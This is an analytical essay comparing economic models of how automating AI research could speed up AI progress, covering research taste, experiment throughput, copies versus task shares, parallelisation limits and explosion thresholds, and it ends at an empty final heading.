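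Even complete financial accounts would miss part of AI's contribution. If a new model does better research on the same chips at the same cost, research effort rises while spending and inference compute stay constant. Cunningham and colleagues handle this by multiplying inference compute by a capability factor, which does not appear in financial accounts. In the price-based version, the deflator would have to track the price of a given amount of AI research work instead of the price of an hour of chip time.

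Companies could easily disclose how they divide their spending. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring AI developers to report information for estimating the returns to research, which would include how they split R&D spending among people, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Cunningham and colleagues would also like companies to publish their total R&D spending each year with their own deflator, since only the companies know what they paid for each input.

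## Experiment throughput and research taste in the AI Futures Model

Spending figures miss gains in the quality of AI research. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) has a separate term for such gains, called research taste. It covers skill at setting research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. The model multiplies taste (τ) by experiment throughput (Q), the rate at which a company gets experiments done:

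R = Q × τ

The authors, who also wrote AI 2027, a detailed scenario of AI development, released this version in December 2025 and revised it in April and August 2026. The revisions changed parameter values and how they were fitted, but effort is still throughput times taste. A new forecast in November used the existing model and parameters.

### From coding labour to experiment throughput

The calculation starts with coding, which the model divides into many tasks. On each task, human and AI work add up:

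G_i = L_i + e_i × K_i

L_i is the number of human coders on task i, K_i is the inference compute that runs coding agents on it, and e_i is the number of human coders that one unit of this compute replaces. The value of e_i depends on effective compute E, which is training compute T multiplied by software efficiency A. Until E reaches the level needed to automate the task, e_i is zero, and after that it rises as a power of E. The share of tasks that AI can automate follows a logistic curve in the logarithm of E. By default the curve levels off at 105 percent, so AI can eventually do all the coding.

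The model combines the labour on each task into total coding labour (G) with a constant-elasticity function. Its elasticity of substitution (σ) is one third, so extra labour on one task can't easily make up for a shortage on another. If AI supplies unlimited labour on half of the tasks and all the human coders move to the other half, total coding labour rises 2.8-fold. If AI covers 90 percent of the tasks, the rise is 32-fold.

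A second constant-elasticity function combines coding labour with experiment compute:

Q = [(1−α) × X^(0.65ρ) + α × G^(0.5ρ)]^(1/ρ)

The median estimate of ρ is −0.155, which corresponds to a σ of 0.87. This σ makes coding and compute mild complements and is within the range of 0.83 to 1 that Davidson considered most likely. The exponents 0.5 and 0.65 represent diminishing returns. For example, four times as many coders achieve only as much as the original team working twice as fast.

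These values come mostly from the authors' judgement about how extreme changes would affect research, such as losing nine tenths of experiment compute or gaining unlimited coding labour. Their 90 percent interval for the speed-up from unlimited coding labour runs from 2 to 201, so they are very unsure how much limited compute would hold research back. The examples below give compute a weight of 0.63, which puts that speed-up at about 20, close to the geometric mean of the interval's endpoints.

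### How AI taste grows and mixes with human taste

In the model, human research taste follows a lognormal distribution. The median researcher at a company has a taste of 1. A researcher at the 99.9th percentile has a taste of 3.7 and so gets 3.7 times as much progress from the same experiments. That percentile is about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, so each standard deviation multiplies taste by about 1.5.

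AI systems are on the same scale. Each doubling of effective compute moves them up by a fixed number of standard deviations, so AI taste grows as a power of effective compute, E^m. The AI Futures Model estimates m from how quickly AI moved through the human range on various other metrics, because there was no direct record of AI taste to use. With co-author Eli Lifland's median parameters, m was 0.248 in December 2025. At that value, doubling software efficiency raises AI taste by 19 percent, and doubling taste takes about four doublings of efficiency. Growth slows as taste approaches an assumed upper limit.

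AI replaces every researcher whose taste is worse than its own, and the company's taste is the average of the resulting workforce. This makes the early gains small, as a calculation with the December 2025 distribution shows:

| AI taste on the human scale | Average taste compared with humans alone |
|---|---|
| One standard deviation below the median | 1.02 |
| Median researcher | 1.12 |
| One standard deviation above | 1.5 |
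| Two standard deviations above | 2.1 |
| 99.9th percentile | 3.4 |

The AI Futures Model calls an AI system at the top human level a superhuman AI researcher, because it makes all human researchers obsolete. From then on, the company's research taste rises as fast as the AI's.

### Taste when experiment compute is scarce

Coding labour is an input to the throughput function, where a fixed supply of compute limits its effect. Taste multiplies the function's output, so this limit doesn't apply to it. The table shows how many times larger research effort becomes when either taste or coding labour rises and everything else stays constant. In the last column, the company has a tenth of its original experiment compute both before and after the rise.

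| Size of the rise | Taste | Coding labour | Coding labour, with a tenth of the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 2 | 1.13 | 1.11 |
| 10-fold | 10 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 100-fold | 100 | 2.1 | 1.9 |

Doubling research taste doubles research effort, whereas the company would need 64 times as much coding labour to get the same result. If the company loses compute, extra coders help less, but doubling taste still doubles effort.

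Equal rises may not be equally easy to achieve, so it also helps to compare the gains from one doubling of software efficiency. Each doubling raises taste, and therefore effort, by 19 percent. For coding to contribute as much, coding labour would have to rise 2.6-fold at the first doubling and by more at each later one. The authors therefore expect coding automation to matter less and less during a takeoff, and taste to drive any software intelligence explosion.

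The AI Futures Model multiplies experiment throughput by research taste. Its developers prefer this approach to the one in Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, which converts every improvement into a larger number of parallel researchers. A separate taste term addresses the earlier complaint that counting identical workers leaves out their quality. But multiplying the two terms assumes that a researcher with twice the taste gets twice as much from each experiment, however few experiments the company can run.

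### The software equation and its threshold

Software efficiency then follows the Jones equation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × Q × τ

Effort has no exponent λ here because Q already includes the diminishing returns. The December 2025 calculation uses a β of 0.315, which gives an r of 1/0.315, or about 3.2. This isn't directly comparable with headcount estimates, most of which are lower, because the units differ. In the example, doubling both coding labour and experiment compute raises throughput only 1.5-fold, so the model implies about 1.9 doublings of efficiency per doubling of both inputs.

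If AI does all the research, hardware is fixed, and extra coding no longer helps, effort rises only through taste, as A^m, so m is the η of the general threshold condition. Progress accelerates if m × r exceeds one, or equivalently if m is larger than β. The AI Futures Model calls this a taste-only singularity. In the median case, m/β is 0.248/0.315, or 0.79, so progress doesn't accelerate, and each doubling of research speed takes about 20 percent longer than the last. But progress does accelerate in 38 percent of the simulations, and in 17 percent each doubling takes at most 70 percent as long as the one before.

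Progress can still be fast below the threshold because the full model also includes growing compute and further coding gains. In the model, superintelligence has a 26 percent chance of arriving within a year of full coding automation and a 43 percent chance of arriving within three years. Lifland raised the three-year figure to 60 percent after considering factors outside the model, including the possibility that companies with abundant AI labour could move to research that needs less compute.

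In August 2026, the AI Futures Project updated its taste parameters after seeing a forthcoming evaluation by P-Zero Research. In preliminary results, Anthropic's model Opus 5 matched human experts on research-taste tasks with checkable answers. Lifland raised his values for the slope (how fast AI taste climbs the human scale) and the ratio of top to median human taste. Two other authors, Brendan Halstead and Daniel Kokotajlo, use higher slopes. The last two columns below show what each pair of values implies if everything else, including β, stays as in December.

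| Author's median values | Slope | Top-to-median ratio | m | m × r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, December 2025 | 2.1 | 3.7 | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| Lifland, August 2026 | 2.3 | 4 | 0.29 | 0.91 |
| Halstead, August 2026 | 2.69 | 4.35 | 0.36 | 1.13 |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | 3 | 4 | 0.38 | 1.19 |

The authors' estimates therefore fall on both sides of the threshold, even though they agree on the form of the model and use similar evidence. The August version also simulates training runs explicitly, because a better algorithm improves the leading AI only once a company has trained a model with it. This delay makes very fast takeoffs less likely at any value of m.

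### Objections to the taste term

Many of the objections come from comments on the LessWrong announcement, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). Thomas Kwa of METR doubted that averaging describes a real laboratory, because the few best researchers set directions for everyone else and so probably contribute more than an average implies. The authors had intended to replace the simple mean but ran out of time. They thought a faithful version would need a compute budget for every human and AI researcher. They also acknowledged that the model leaves out ways human and AI taste might complement each other.

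The choice of average affects how much taste jumps when AI takes over more than how fast it grows afterwards. If only the best researcher's taste counted, the company's taste would start at 3.7, and an AI matching that researcher would not raise it. Under averaging, the same AI would raise taste 3.4-fold. Further improvements in the AI would raise taste at the same rate under either rule, so m and the threshold would not change.

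Kwa also questioned whether taste keeps growing exponentially far above the human range. If it does, an AI nine standard deviations above the median would have ideas about 50 times as good as the median researcher's, and nobody knows whether such ideas exist. An author replied that the upper limit slows growth in practice and that a survey with 12 responses supports the exponential form within the human range. In that survey, the gain in taste per standard deviation was nearly the same from the 90th percentile to the top as from the median to the top. The survey is weak evidence even about human researchers, because it records only 12 people's impressions, and it provides no evidence about superhuman taste.

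Measuring taste is hard because there is often no agreed right answer. Anthropic built a benchmark called TASTE from the preferences of experienced AI safety researchers. Researchers often disagree about proposals, so the benchmark focuses on cases where they agree. That makes the scores more reliable but leaves out the contested choices where exceptional taste might matter most. A benchmark that scores agreement with humans also cannot detect taste better than theirs. *TastyBench* avoids expert judges by ranking papers according to how quickly they gain citations, but citations also reflect fashion and the authors' fame. Neither benchmark measures how much more progress a laboratory would make with better choices and the same compute, which is the quantity the model needs.

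Another commenter objected to treating taste as a general ability. On this view, taste is a set of rules of thumb, learned from earlier experiments, about which experiments will be informative. The rules become less reliable as research moves into unfamiliar territory, so a laboratory has to keep renewing them. An AI that had read every textbook would have a good start but would still need new experiments to maintain its taste. If this is right, taste depends on throughput, and a shortage of experiment compute would eventually slow both factors in R. The model's main reason for expecting progress to continue on scarce compute would then be much weaker, though how much weaker depends on how far taste carries over from one generation of models to the next, which nobody has measured.

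Kwa's remaining objection was that the model gives fixed percentages of compute to training, experiments and coding agents, although a company could choose the best split at each moment. An author answered that the team had expected this to matter less than other issues, and that "optimal" is hard to define. For example, a company that wanted the best possible model at the end of the year would spend all its compute on experiments and then, at some point, switch all of it to training. The author suggested testing the split by counting how many extra experiment chips would make up for losing one chip that runs coding agents. The number would be one if the split were optimal, and the author bet that it isn't one in the model.

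A better split would raise effort, so fixed percentages probably make the forecasts somewhat too slow. In the example, once AI does all the coding and coding labour is 100 times its original level, the best split has about three chips running experiments for every one running AI coders.

### METR's simpler model

Kwa's own model has 8 parameters, against 33 in the AI Futures Model. He built it in about 15 hours and published it in February 2026 as METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. It doesn't separate research taste from other skills, and its formula for effort is

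R = (L/(1−f))^α × C^ζ

Here f is the share of research tasks that AI has automated and C is total compute. Kwa assumes that AI finishes its tasks quickly and that extra work on one task can't replace work on another. Humans work only on the remaining tasks. If f is 0.9, each of those tasks gets ten times as many people, so research labour rises tenfold, however much AI labour is available.

Efficiency again follows the Jones equation. The automated share rises along a logistic curve in the logarithm of C × A, but it never reaches 100 percent. A parameter v sets how steeply it rises. Kwa drew the ranges from other models and from asking around:

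- Efficiency was growing fivefold a year in January 2026, when AI had automated 25 to 50 percent of research tasks.
- The exponents α and ζ add up to between 0.8 and 1, and labour's part of the total is 12 to 35 percent.
- β is between 0.3 and 1, and 1/v is between 1.5 and 4.2.
- Staff doubles every year until 2029 and then grows by 10 percent a year. Compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly afterwards.

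The median date for more than 99 percent automation is late 2032 in the note's summary and mid-2032 in its list of observations. In most simulations, research output by 2035 is 300 to 3,000 times its starting level, and software efficiency is at least 1,000 times its starting level.

Most of that growth in output comes from compute. In the middle of Kwa's ranges, α is about 0.21 and ζ about 0.69. Compute grows roughly 1,000-fold by 2035, which multiplies output by about 120. Hiring adds a factor of less than two. Raising the automated share from 37.5 to 99.9 percent increases labour 625-fold, but because α is small, this near-complete automation of research directly multiplies output by only about four. Together, the three factors multiply output by about 800, well inside the reported range.

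### Which differences come from the definition of effort

The AI Futures Model and METR's model give similar dates for the automation of research. In December 2025, the AI Futures Model with Kokotajlo's parameters had a median of 2030 for a superhuman AI researcher, about two years before METR's median for 99 percent automation. The milestones aren't identical, so the gap is only approximate.

Assumptions unrelated to effort can shift the dates much further. The December version extrapolates AI time horizons to estimate how much effective compute full coding automation requires. Kwa found that changing one parameter, which sets whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, could move coding automation from 2028 to 2049. Kokotajlo reported a delay from 2029 to 2034 when he replaced faster-than-exponential growth in time horizons with exponential growth. Kwa left time horizons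 out for this reason and set efficiency growth directly. In August, the AI Futures Project added two alternatives to time horizons, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on estimates of how much AI speeds up coding.

The definition of effort has smaller effects on the date, and some of them cancel. Kwa multiplies powers of labour and compute, which corresponds to a σ of one, while the AI Futures Model treats them as mild complements. His choice brings automation forward because neither input can cap effort. Lifland had rejected it because unlimited compute would then bring unlimited progress. Kwa replied that this is less implausible than it sounds, and that the ratio of labour to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold in the relevant period. His assumption that tasks cannot replace one another delays automation. With 90 percent of tasks automated, his labour term rises at most 10-fold,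 compared with 32-fold for coding in the AI Futures Model. Labour's share of the exponents hardly affects his median date because labour and compute both grow quickly.

The AI Futures Project's model behind AI 2027 counted only labour as an input to software research. When the project revised its forecasts, adding experiment compute delayed the forecast for superhuman coding by about a year, out of a total delay of about five years. Another two years came from lower estimates of the gains from early automation, partly because the old model had neglected diminishing returns.

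The definition of research effort matters much more after automation. If compute and staff stop growing and f is close to one, the unautomated share in METR's model shrinks in proportion to A^(−v), so effort rises as A^(α×v). Progress accelerates only if α × v exceeds β. Even the most favourable values in Kwa's ranges give 0.35 × 0.67 = 0.23, which is below the β of 0.3, so progress on fixed compute always slows. In the AI Futures Model, the taste term alone can raise effort growth above the threshold for acceleration, and it did in 38 percent of the original simulations. Kwa therefore presents his model as a forecast of when automation arrives, not of the takeoff that follows, and notes that superhuman taste could make that takeoff faster.

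### The acceleration of 2026

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, a speed-up that both models now have to explain. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI accounts for a 1.7-fold acceleration. Even their most aggressive August forecast gave less than a 4 percent chance of an effect that large by then, and they conclude that the model was wrong.

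The throughput formula suggests why a 1.7-fold rise in effort seemed so unlikely. In the example, coding labour would have to rise 22-fold to produce it, and in the August version a 32-fold rise corresponds to full coding automation. The figure is easier to reach if AI also has a modest level of research taste. A tenfold rise in coding labour raises effort 1.5-fold, and an AI with the taste of a median researcher adds 12 percent, which brings the total to about 1.7-fold. When Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulations that matched the new estimate, AI taste in the median case had reached the level of a median researcher by September 2026. The median date for a superhuman AI researcher in these simulations is February 2027. Requiring the simulations to match a 1.2-fold acceleration in May as well slows the forecast.

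The same 1.7-fold increase would be hard to reconcile with METR's simpler model. At that model's middle values, effort rises 1.7-fold only once AI has automated about 92 percent of research tasks, whereas Kwa assumed 25 to 50 percent for January.

The inference to taste depends on the claim that AI caused the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that experiment compute is a likely cause. METR had found that faster growth in training compute explained little of the acceleration, but experiments use a separate part of the budget. In the example, 3.8 times as much experiment compute would raise effort 1.7-fold with no change in coding or taste. If extra experiments caused part of the acceleration, the filtered simulations overestimate AI's taste, and their 2027 forecast is too early.

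## Automated labour: counting copies or counting tasks

Any forecast of research after automation needs a figure for automated labour (N), the research work of AI systems measured in human-researcher equivalents. Some modellers count how many copies of an AI researcher the available chips could run. Others estimate the share of research tasks AI can do and its output on them. The two approaches differ most while AI is still worse than people at part of the job, because counting copies does not account for the work they cannot do.

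### Twenty million researchers

Chan and colleagues set out a copy count in the supplementary materials to their article. Language models produce text in tokens, which are usually a little shorter than a word. OpenAI has enough inference compute to generate about 10^13 tokens a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced an average of 5 × 10^5 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues treat as one researcher's working day. Dividing one by the other gives the size of the workforce:

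N = 10^13 / (5 × 10^5) = 2 × 10^7

The estimate is 20 million researchers. The number of tokens per working day could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, so the estimate ranges from 2 million to 200 million. Leading AI companies currently employ thousands of researchers.

The calculation assumes that AI has reached expert level and costs about as much to run as today's systems. But the token figure comes from models well short of that level, and a better system may need to think for longer to do an expert's work. The calculation also assumes that all of OpenAI's inference compute goes to research. If customers used 90 percent of it, the workforce would be 2 million.

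Constant errors of this kind change only the initial jump. Whether research then accelerates depends on how fast the workforce grows. According to Chan and colleagues, the current pace of efficiency improvements would expand a fully automated workforce 100-fold within months or years, while the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. Their range is wide because the price of running a model of fixed ability has fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on which ability is held fixed. Cheaper hardware accounts for some of that fall. Better algorithms alone contributed about 3.2-fold a year on the measure Karthik Tadepalli prefers in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, and at that rate the workforce would take about four years to grow 100-fold.

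Chan and colleagues forecast the speed of progress by assuming that effort rises in proportion to efficiency. They average Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three fields, which gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. Each doubling of efficiency then takes about 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast after about a year and a half. This λ is implausibly high, however, and with a λ of 0.6 and the same ratio of λ to β, a tenfold acceleration takes about three years.

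This forecast starts from today's pace and leaves out the initial jump in labour. Including that jump in the same equation gives absurd results. If 20 million AI researchers replaced 2,000 people, labour would rise 10,000-fold, and with a λ of 1.40, progress would immediately become 400,000 times as fast. Even with a λ of 0.6, it would become 250 times as fast.

### Thirty copies at thirty times human speed

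Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden of Forethought estimate the initial jump separately. They consider an AI system that can replace each researcher at a company with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a human, which raises research labour 900-fold. They stipulate both figures of 30 to define full automation and do not derive them from a count of chips.

Progress speeds up by much less. In their simplest calculation, experiment compute stays fixed and labour has an exponent of 0.5. Extra copies also duplicate some of each other's work, so their contribution has a further exponent of 0.6:

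speed-up from 30 copies = 30^(0.5 × 0.6) = 2.8

speed-up from 30 times the speed = 30^0.5 = 5.5

Together these make progress about 15 times as fast. Faster thinking speeds up progress more than extra copies do because it does not add to the duplication of work. If the whole 900-fold increase came from copies, progress would be only 7.7 times as fast, and if it all came from speed, 30 times. A single figure for N does not show this difference. Twenty million researchers at human speed and 200,000 at 100 times human speed do the same number of researcher-days of work, but the smaller, faster group would make more progress.

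Davidson and Houlden compare the result with estimates from five AI researchers. The researchers' direct estimates of the effect of this much extra labour imply 10 times as much software progress, while their answers about each source of speed-up separately imply 28 times as much. The forecast uses a range of 2 to 32 with a median of 8. These figures are deliberately cautious, partly because weaker AI systems will already have made the easiest discoveries.

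The simulation then holds hardware fixed. It starts with an r between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and lowers r steadily as software approaches its ultimate limits, which Davidson and Houlden place 6 to 16 orders of magnitude away. They estimate about a 60 percent chance that software improvements alone will compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that they will compress more than ten. A year of progress here means a year of overall AI progress at recent rates. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of that progress to software, so three years of it require six years' worth of software gains.

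These probabilities depend more on the assumed jump than on the feedback loop. If research stayed at the same speed after the jump, a sixfold jump would produce six years of software gains in one year, enough to reach the three-year mark. A 20-fold jump would be enough for the ten-year mark. In the assumed distribution, 60 percent of jumps are larger than sixfold and 17 percent larger than 20-fold. The full simulation gives probabilities of 57 and 18 percent for the two marks, so the runs that accelerate and the runs that slow down roughly cancel out. The number and speed of the first automated researchers therefore strongly affect this forecast, although they don't affect r.

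### Converting intelligence into headcount

New software can make AI researchers more capable as well as more numerous. Forethought measures both gains in copies, so any improvement as useful as doubling the number of copies counts as one doubling of software. To convert capability into copies, Davidson and Houlden estimate that doubling training efficiency, and using the gain to train a more capable model, is as useful as two doublings of copies. Small machine-learning experiments suggest about 1.7 doublings, and studies of human productivity suggest 2.5.

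The estimate of r starts from the computer vision figure of 1.4 and applies five adjustments. The table shows the published values next to those that follow if a doubling of training efficiency is worth only one doubling of copies.

| Adjustment | r at an exchange rate of 2 | r at an exchange rate of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision estimate | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| More capable models | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| Improvements after the main training run | 4 | 2 |
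| Experiment compute stops growing | 3 | 1.5 |
| No larger hardware on which to find new algorithms | 1.7 | 0.85 |
| Software is closer to its limits by 2030 | 1.2 | 0.6 |

Changing the exchange rate alone moves the final estimate across the threshold. The estimate of r is 1.0 with the exchange rate from machine-learning experiments and 1.5 with the rate from human productivity studies. Davidson and Houlden also estimate r for running efficiency alone, without any conversion, and get between 1 and 2, but that estimate leaves out the three reductions in the last rows of the table.

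Some researchers doubt that any exchange rate exists. Tadepalli points out that a model that adds up researchers implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. By the same logic, enough copies of a weak AI could replace a strong one. Chan and colleagues share the doubt but note that if no number of mediocre researchers can equal one exceptional researcher, an AI that becomes exceptional adds more to research effort than a proportional conversion allows, and the true r is higher. So a copy count probably overstates automated labour while AI is weak at some essential part of research, and understates the gain once AI becomes strong at it.

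### Limits to parallel work

Even equally capable copies may not be able to work fully in parallel. The Jones equation allows for duplicated work through λ, but it still implies that every doubling of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, without limit. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, finds this implausible. He argues that no number of today's engineers, using today's tools, could double the productivity of a robot-making factory in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test some improvements before they can start on the next.

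Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, adds an input called parallelisation technology. It covers everything that helps researchers divide their work, coordinate it and combine the results, such as Anthropic's agent teams. At any moment, this technology limits how much research labour a project can use productively. Effort therefore depends on whichever is scarcer, the labour or the means of using it in parallel.

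A simplified version shows what this does to the threshold. Let P be the largest workforce that current tools can use, so that effort is the smaller of N and P. On fixed hardware, N rises in proportion to efficiency. Trammell distinguishes three cases:

- P grows at least as fast as N. The limit never matters for long, and progress accelerates whenever r is above one.
- P grows more slowly than N but faster than the technological frontier. Progress still accelerates, but more slowly.
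- P grows only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth. Automation may raise the growth rate, but it does not start an indefinite acceleration.

If P rises as A^η, with η below one, P eventually determines the pace of progress. The earlier condition then applies, and progress accelerates only if η × r exceeds one. With an r of 1.59, that requires η to be above 0.63. An r above one is still necessary for an explosion but no longer sufficient.

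Trammell sees two reasons why AI research cannot run entirely in parallel. Experiments contain steps that depend on earlier steps, so extra chips allow more experiments at once but do not finish each one sooner. Researchers also have to avoid repeating each other's work and learn from each other's results. This coordination should be much easier for automated researchers than for people, because new copies can start with the same knowledge and read the same experiment logs, without years of training. That would raise P sharply, but only once, when AI takes over the research. But identical copies tend to share blind spots. In Trammell's example, Einstein paired with Niels Bohr might have made faster progress on quantum mechanics than a hundred copies of Einstein.

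*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) takes the more extreme position that insight is fundamentally serial. On this view, automation can speed up routine work such as tuning and scaling experiments, but adding copies does not help with new architectures or theories. An AI that thinks 100 times as fast as a person could still fit a year of insights into a few days. This argument supports treating speed separately, as Forethought does, though a faster AI would still have to wait for experiments, and Chan and colleagues note that training runs can take three months or more.

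Nobody has measured how quickly P grows. In the past there were probably too few researchers for the limit to matter much, so historical estimates of r contain little information about it. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. Fixing the period helps separate the inefficiency of working in parallel from the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how much they change the limit.

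### From copies to tasks

Counting tasks instead of copies goes back to Davidson's 2023 takeoff model, published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The model defines takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could automate all of them. An accompanying post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, explains that capabilities rise continuously with training compute and better algorithms. Automation is therefore gradual, with no single moment when AI researchers replace human ones.

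The economist Benjamin Jones (not the Charles Jones of the growth equation) applies a similar idea to research in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*. In his model, AI's effect on a field depends on the share of research tasks AI performs, how productive it is at those tasks and how strong the bottlenecks are. Tadepalli's model has the same three elements and adds the feedback from AI progress to AI research.

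In the model, research consists of many tasks, and AI can do a share f of them. Each unit of inference compute produces e units of work on those tasks, measured in human-researcher equivalents, so K units of compute provide automated labour of N = e × K. Within an automated task, AI and human work add up. Across tasks, work combines with an elasticity of substitution σ below one, so more work on some tasks cannot fully make up for too little on others. The company assigns people and compute to get as much research done as possible.

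When AI labour is plentiful, the best plan is to put everyone on the tasks that AI cannot do. Research effort is then

R = [f^(1/σ) × N^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−f)^(1/σ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

This plan is best when f is at most N/(L+N). Above that, the automated tasks get too little AI labour, so some people should return to them, and effort is L + N.

Tadepalli calls f capability and e efficiency, using both words in unusual senses. Writing better code at the same cost counts as an efficiency gain, because the model produces more on a task it could already do. Capability rises only when AI can do a new task. The Radford objection therefore still applies within each task, where enough poor work can replace good work, but adding copies can no longer make up for a task that AI cannot do at all.

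### The ceiling on research effort

Now let AI labour become unlimited. Since σ is below one, the exponent on N is negative and the first term in the brackets shrinks to zero. What remains is

R = L × (1−f)^(−1/(1−σ))

This is the most research the company can do while people still have to perform the remaining tasks. At Tadepalli's baseline σ of 0.61, the exponent is −1/0.39, or −2.56. If AI can do half the tasks, the ceiling is 2^2.56, or about 6 times what the human researchers could do alone. If it can do 90 percent, the ceiling is 10^2.56, or about 370 times. With a σ of zero, the ceilings would be only 2 and 10 times. The AI Futures Model's limits on coding labour, 2.8 and 32, come from the same formula with a σ of one third.

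When AI labour is limited, effort stays below the ceiling. The table shows effort as a multiple of what people could do alone, with σ = 0.61.

| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour 10 times human labour | 1,000 times | 10,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.3 | 5.8 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 11 | 207 | 315 | 366 |
| 99% | 11 | 960 | 7,800 | 130,000 |

Effort increases greatly only if there are many AI copies and they can do most of the tasks. In the top row, where AI can do only half of the tasks, raising AI labour from 10 to 10,000 times human labour adds less than 40 percent to effort. Twenty million copies at a company with 2,000 researchers would thus increase effort less than sixfold. In the column for 10 times human labour, effort never exceeds 11, even if AI can do nearly everything, because the same AI labour has to cover more tasks.

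The same reasoning gives the conditions for an explosion. Hardware and human staff are fixed, and A can stand for the inference efficiency e, so N rises in proportion to A. Suppose that the share of tasks left to people shrinks as A^(−v). The ceiling then rises as A^(v/(1−σ)), and in the long run effort follows whichever grows more slowly, AI labour or the ceiling. Progress accelerates only if both of these exceed one:

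efficiency returns = r

capability returns = r × v/(1−σ)

The task model keeps the copy-counting models' condition on efficiency and adds a second, that the human share of tasks must shrink fast enough. Unlike those models, it does not start from full automation. The human share approaches zero but never reaches it, and progress can still accelerate if both conditions hold.

### Estimating the two returns

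The figure for efficiency returns is the estimate of r that Tadepalli derived from headcount, given earlier as 0.92/0.86 = 1.07, with a 95 percent interval from 0.45 to 2.52. At the central estimate, each doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than is needed to keep progress from slowing.

The capability returns are harder to estimate because nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons instead. He assumes that AI can do all tasks shorter than its time horizon and none that are longer, and that the share of working hours in tasks longer than T falls as T^(−k). Each doubling of the time horizon then divides the human share of the work by 2^k. Using the 96 tasks in METR's suite that have measured human completion times, he estimates that k is 1.31, which means each doubling automates 60 percent of the work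 that people still do.

Time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, which is 1.93 log points a year. Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of that growth to software. So with fixed hardware, the human share of the work would shrink by

1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93 = 1.16 log points a year

He divides this by 1−σ and by the growth in staff to get capability returns of 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22. At 3.45, each doubling of cumulative research raises the ceiling on effort about 11-fold.

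The estimate of k is fragile. The tasks in METR's suite have clear goals and automatic scoring, and their lengths reflect what its designers chose to include. Only 15 of the 96 tasks take longer than four hours, and none takes longer than 18.5, but research also includes projects that last for months. If these make up a large share of the work, k is lower and automation takes longer. Fitting the curve to tasks longer than one hour, instead of four, gives a k of 0.52 and lowers the capability returns to about 1.4, which is still higher than the efficiency returns. But according to Chan and colleagues, time horizons have doubled about every three months since 2024. With the other inputs unchanged, that pace would raise the capability returns to about 5.

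σ is also a guess. No one has estimated how well AI labour substitutes for people across research tasks, and the baseline of 0.61 comes from a model of the wider economy. If σ is zero, the bottom of Tadepalli's range, the capability returns fall to about 1.3. If k is also 0.52, they fall to about 0.5, and capability becomes the obstacle.

### An explosion in half of the simulations

Tadepalli then made 200,000 random draws of all six inputs from their ranges. The efficiency returns exceeded one in 56 percent of draws and the capability returns in 85 percent. Both exceeded one, producing an explosion, in 49 percent. Only the efficiency returns fell short in 37 percent, only the capability returns in 7 percent, and both in the remaining 7 percent. The median for the capability returns was 2.01, below the baseline of 3.45, because the ranges for k and σ extend much further below their baseline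 values than above them.

Tadepalli warns against reading the 49 percent as the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the ranges he chose. He is more confident that efficiency is the likely bottleneck, because efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80 percent of draws. The baseline is so close to the threshold that reducing efficiency returns by about 6 percent would prevent an explosion in the model, however fast capability improved.

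The growth rate of efficiency also accounts for most of the uncertainty. Knowing it exactly would remove 45 percent of the variance in whether an explosion occurs. Knowing the growth of research effort would remove 11 percent, and no other single input would remove more than 2 percent. Knowing all five other inputs together would remove only 24 percent. An explosion never occurred in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth, but it occurred in 85 percent of the fastest fifth.

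This may still understate the disagreement about efficiency. Tadepalli's figure of 0.92 is a weighted average of four estimates. Dividing each by the growth in staff gives a different value for the efficiency returns:

| What the estimate measures | Growth (log points per year) | Weight | Efficiency returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of running open models on science questions, without hardware gains | 1.17 | 1/2 | 1.36 |
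| Compute to train language models | 0.99 | 1/6 | 1.15 |
| Compute to train vision models | 0.92 | 1/6 | 1.07 |
| Gains in language models that do not depend on scale | 0.09 | 1/6 | 0.10 |

The simulation draws efficiency growth from a single distribution around the average of the four estimates, with a range from 0.42 to 2.02, so it practically never uses a value near the lowest estimate. If each draw used one of the four estimates, picked according to their weights, a sixth of the draws would use the lowest, and almost none of those would produce an explosion. A sixth may be too much weight for that estimate, since it leaves out most of the progress that depends on scale. But it is uncertain how much of that progress would continue on fixed hardware.

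### Human headcount in the past, AI labour in the forecast

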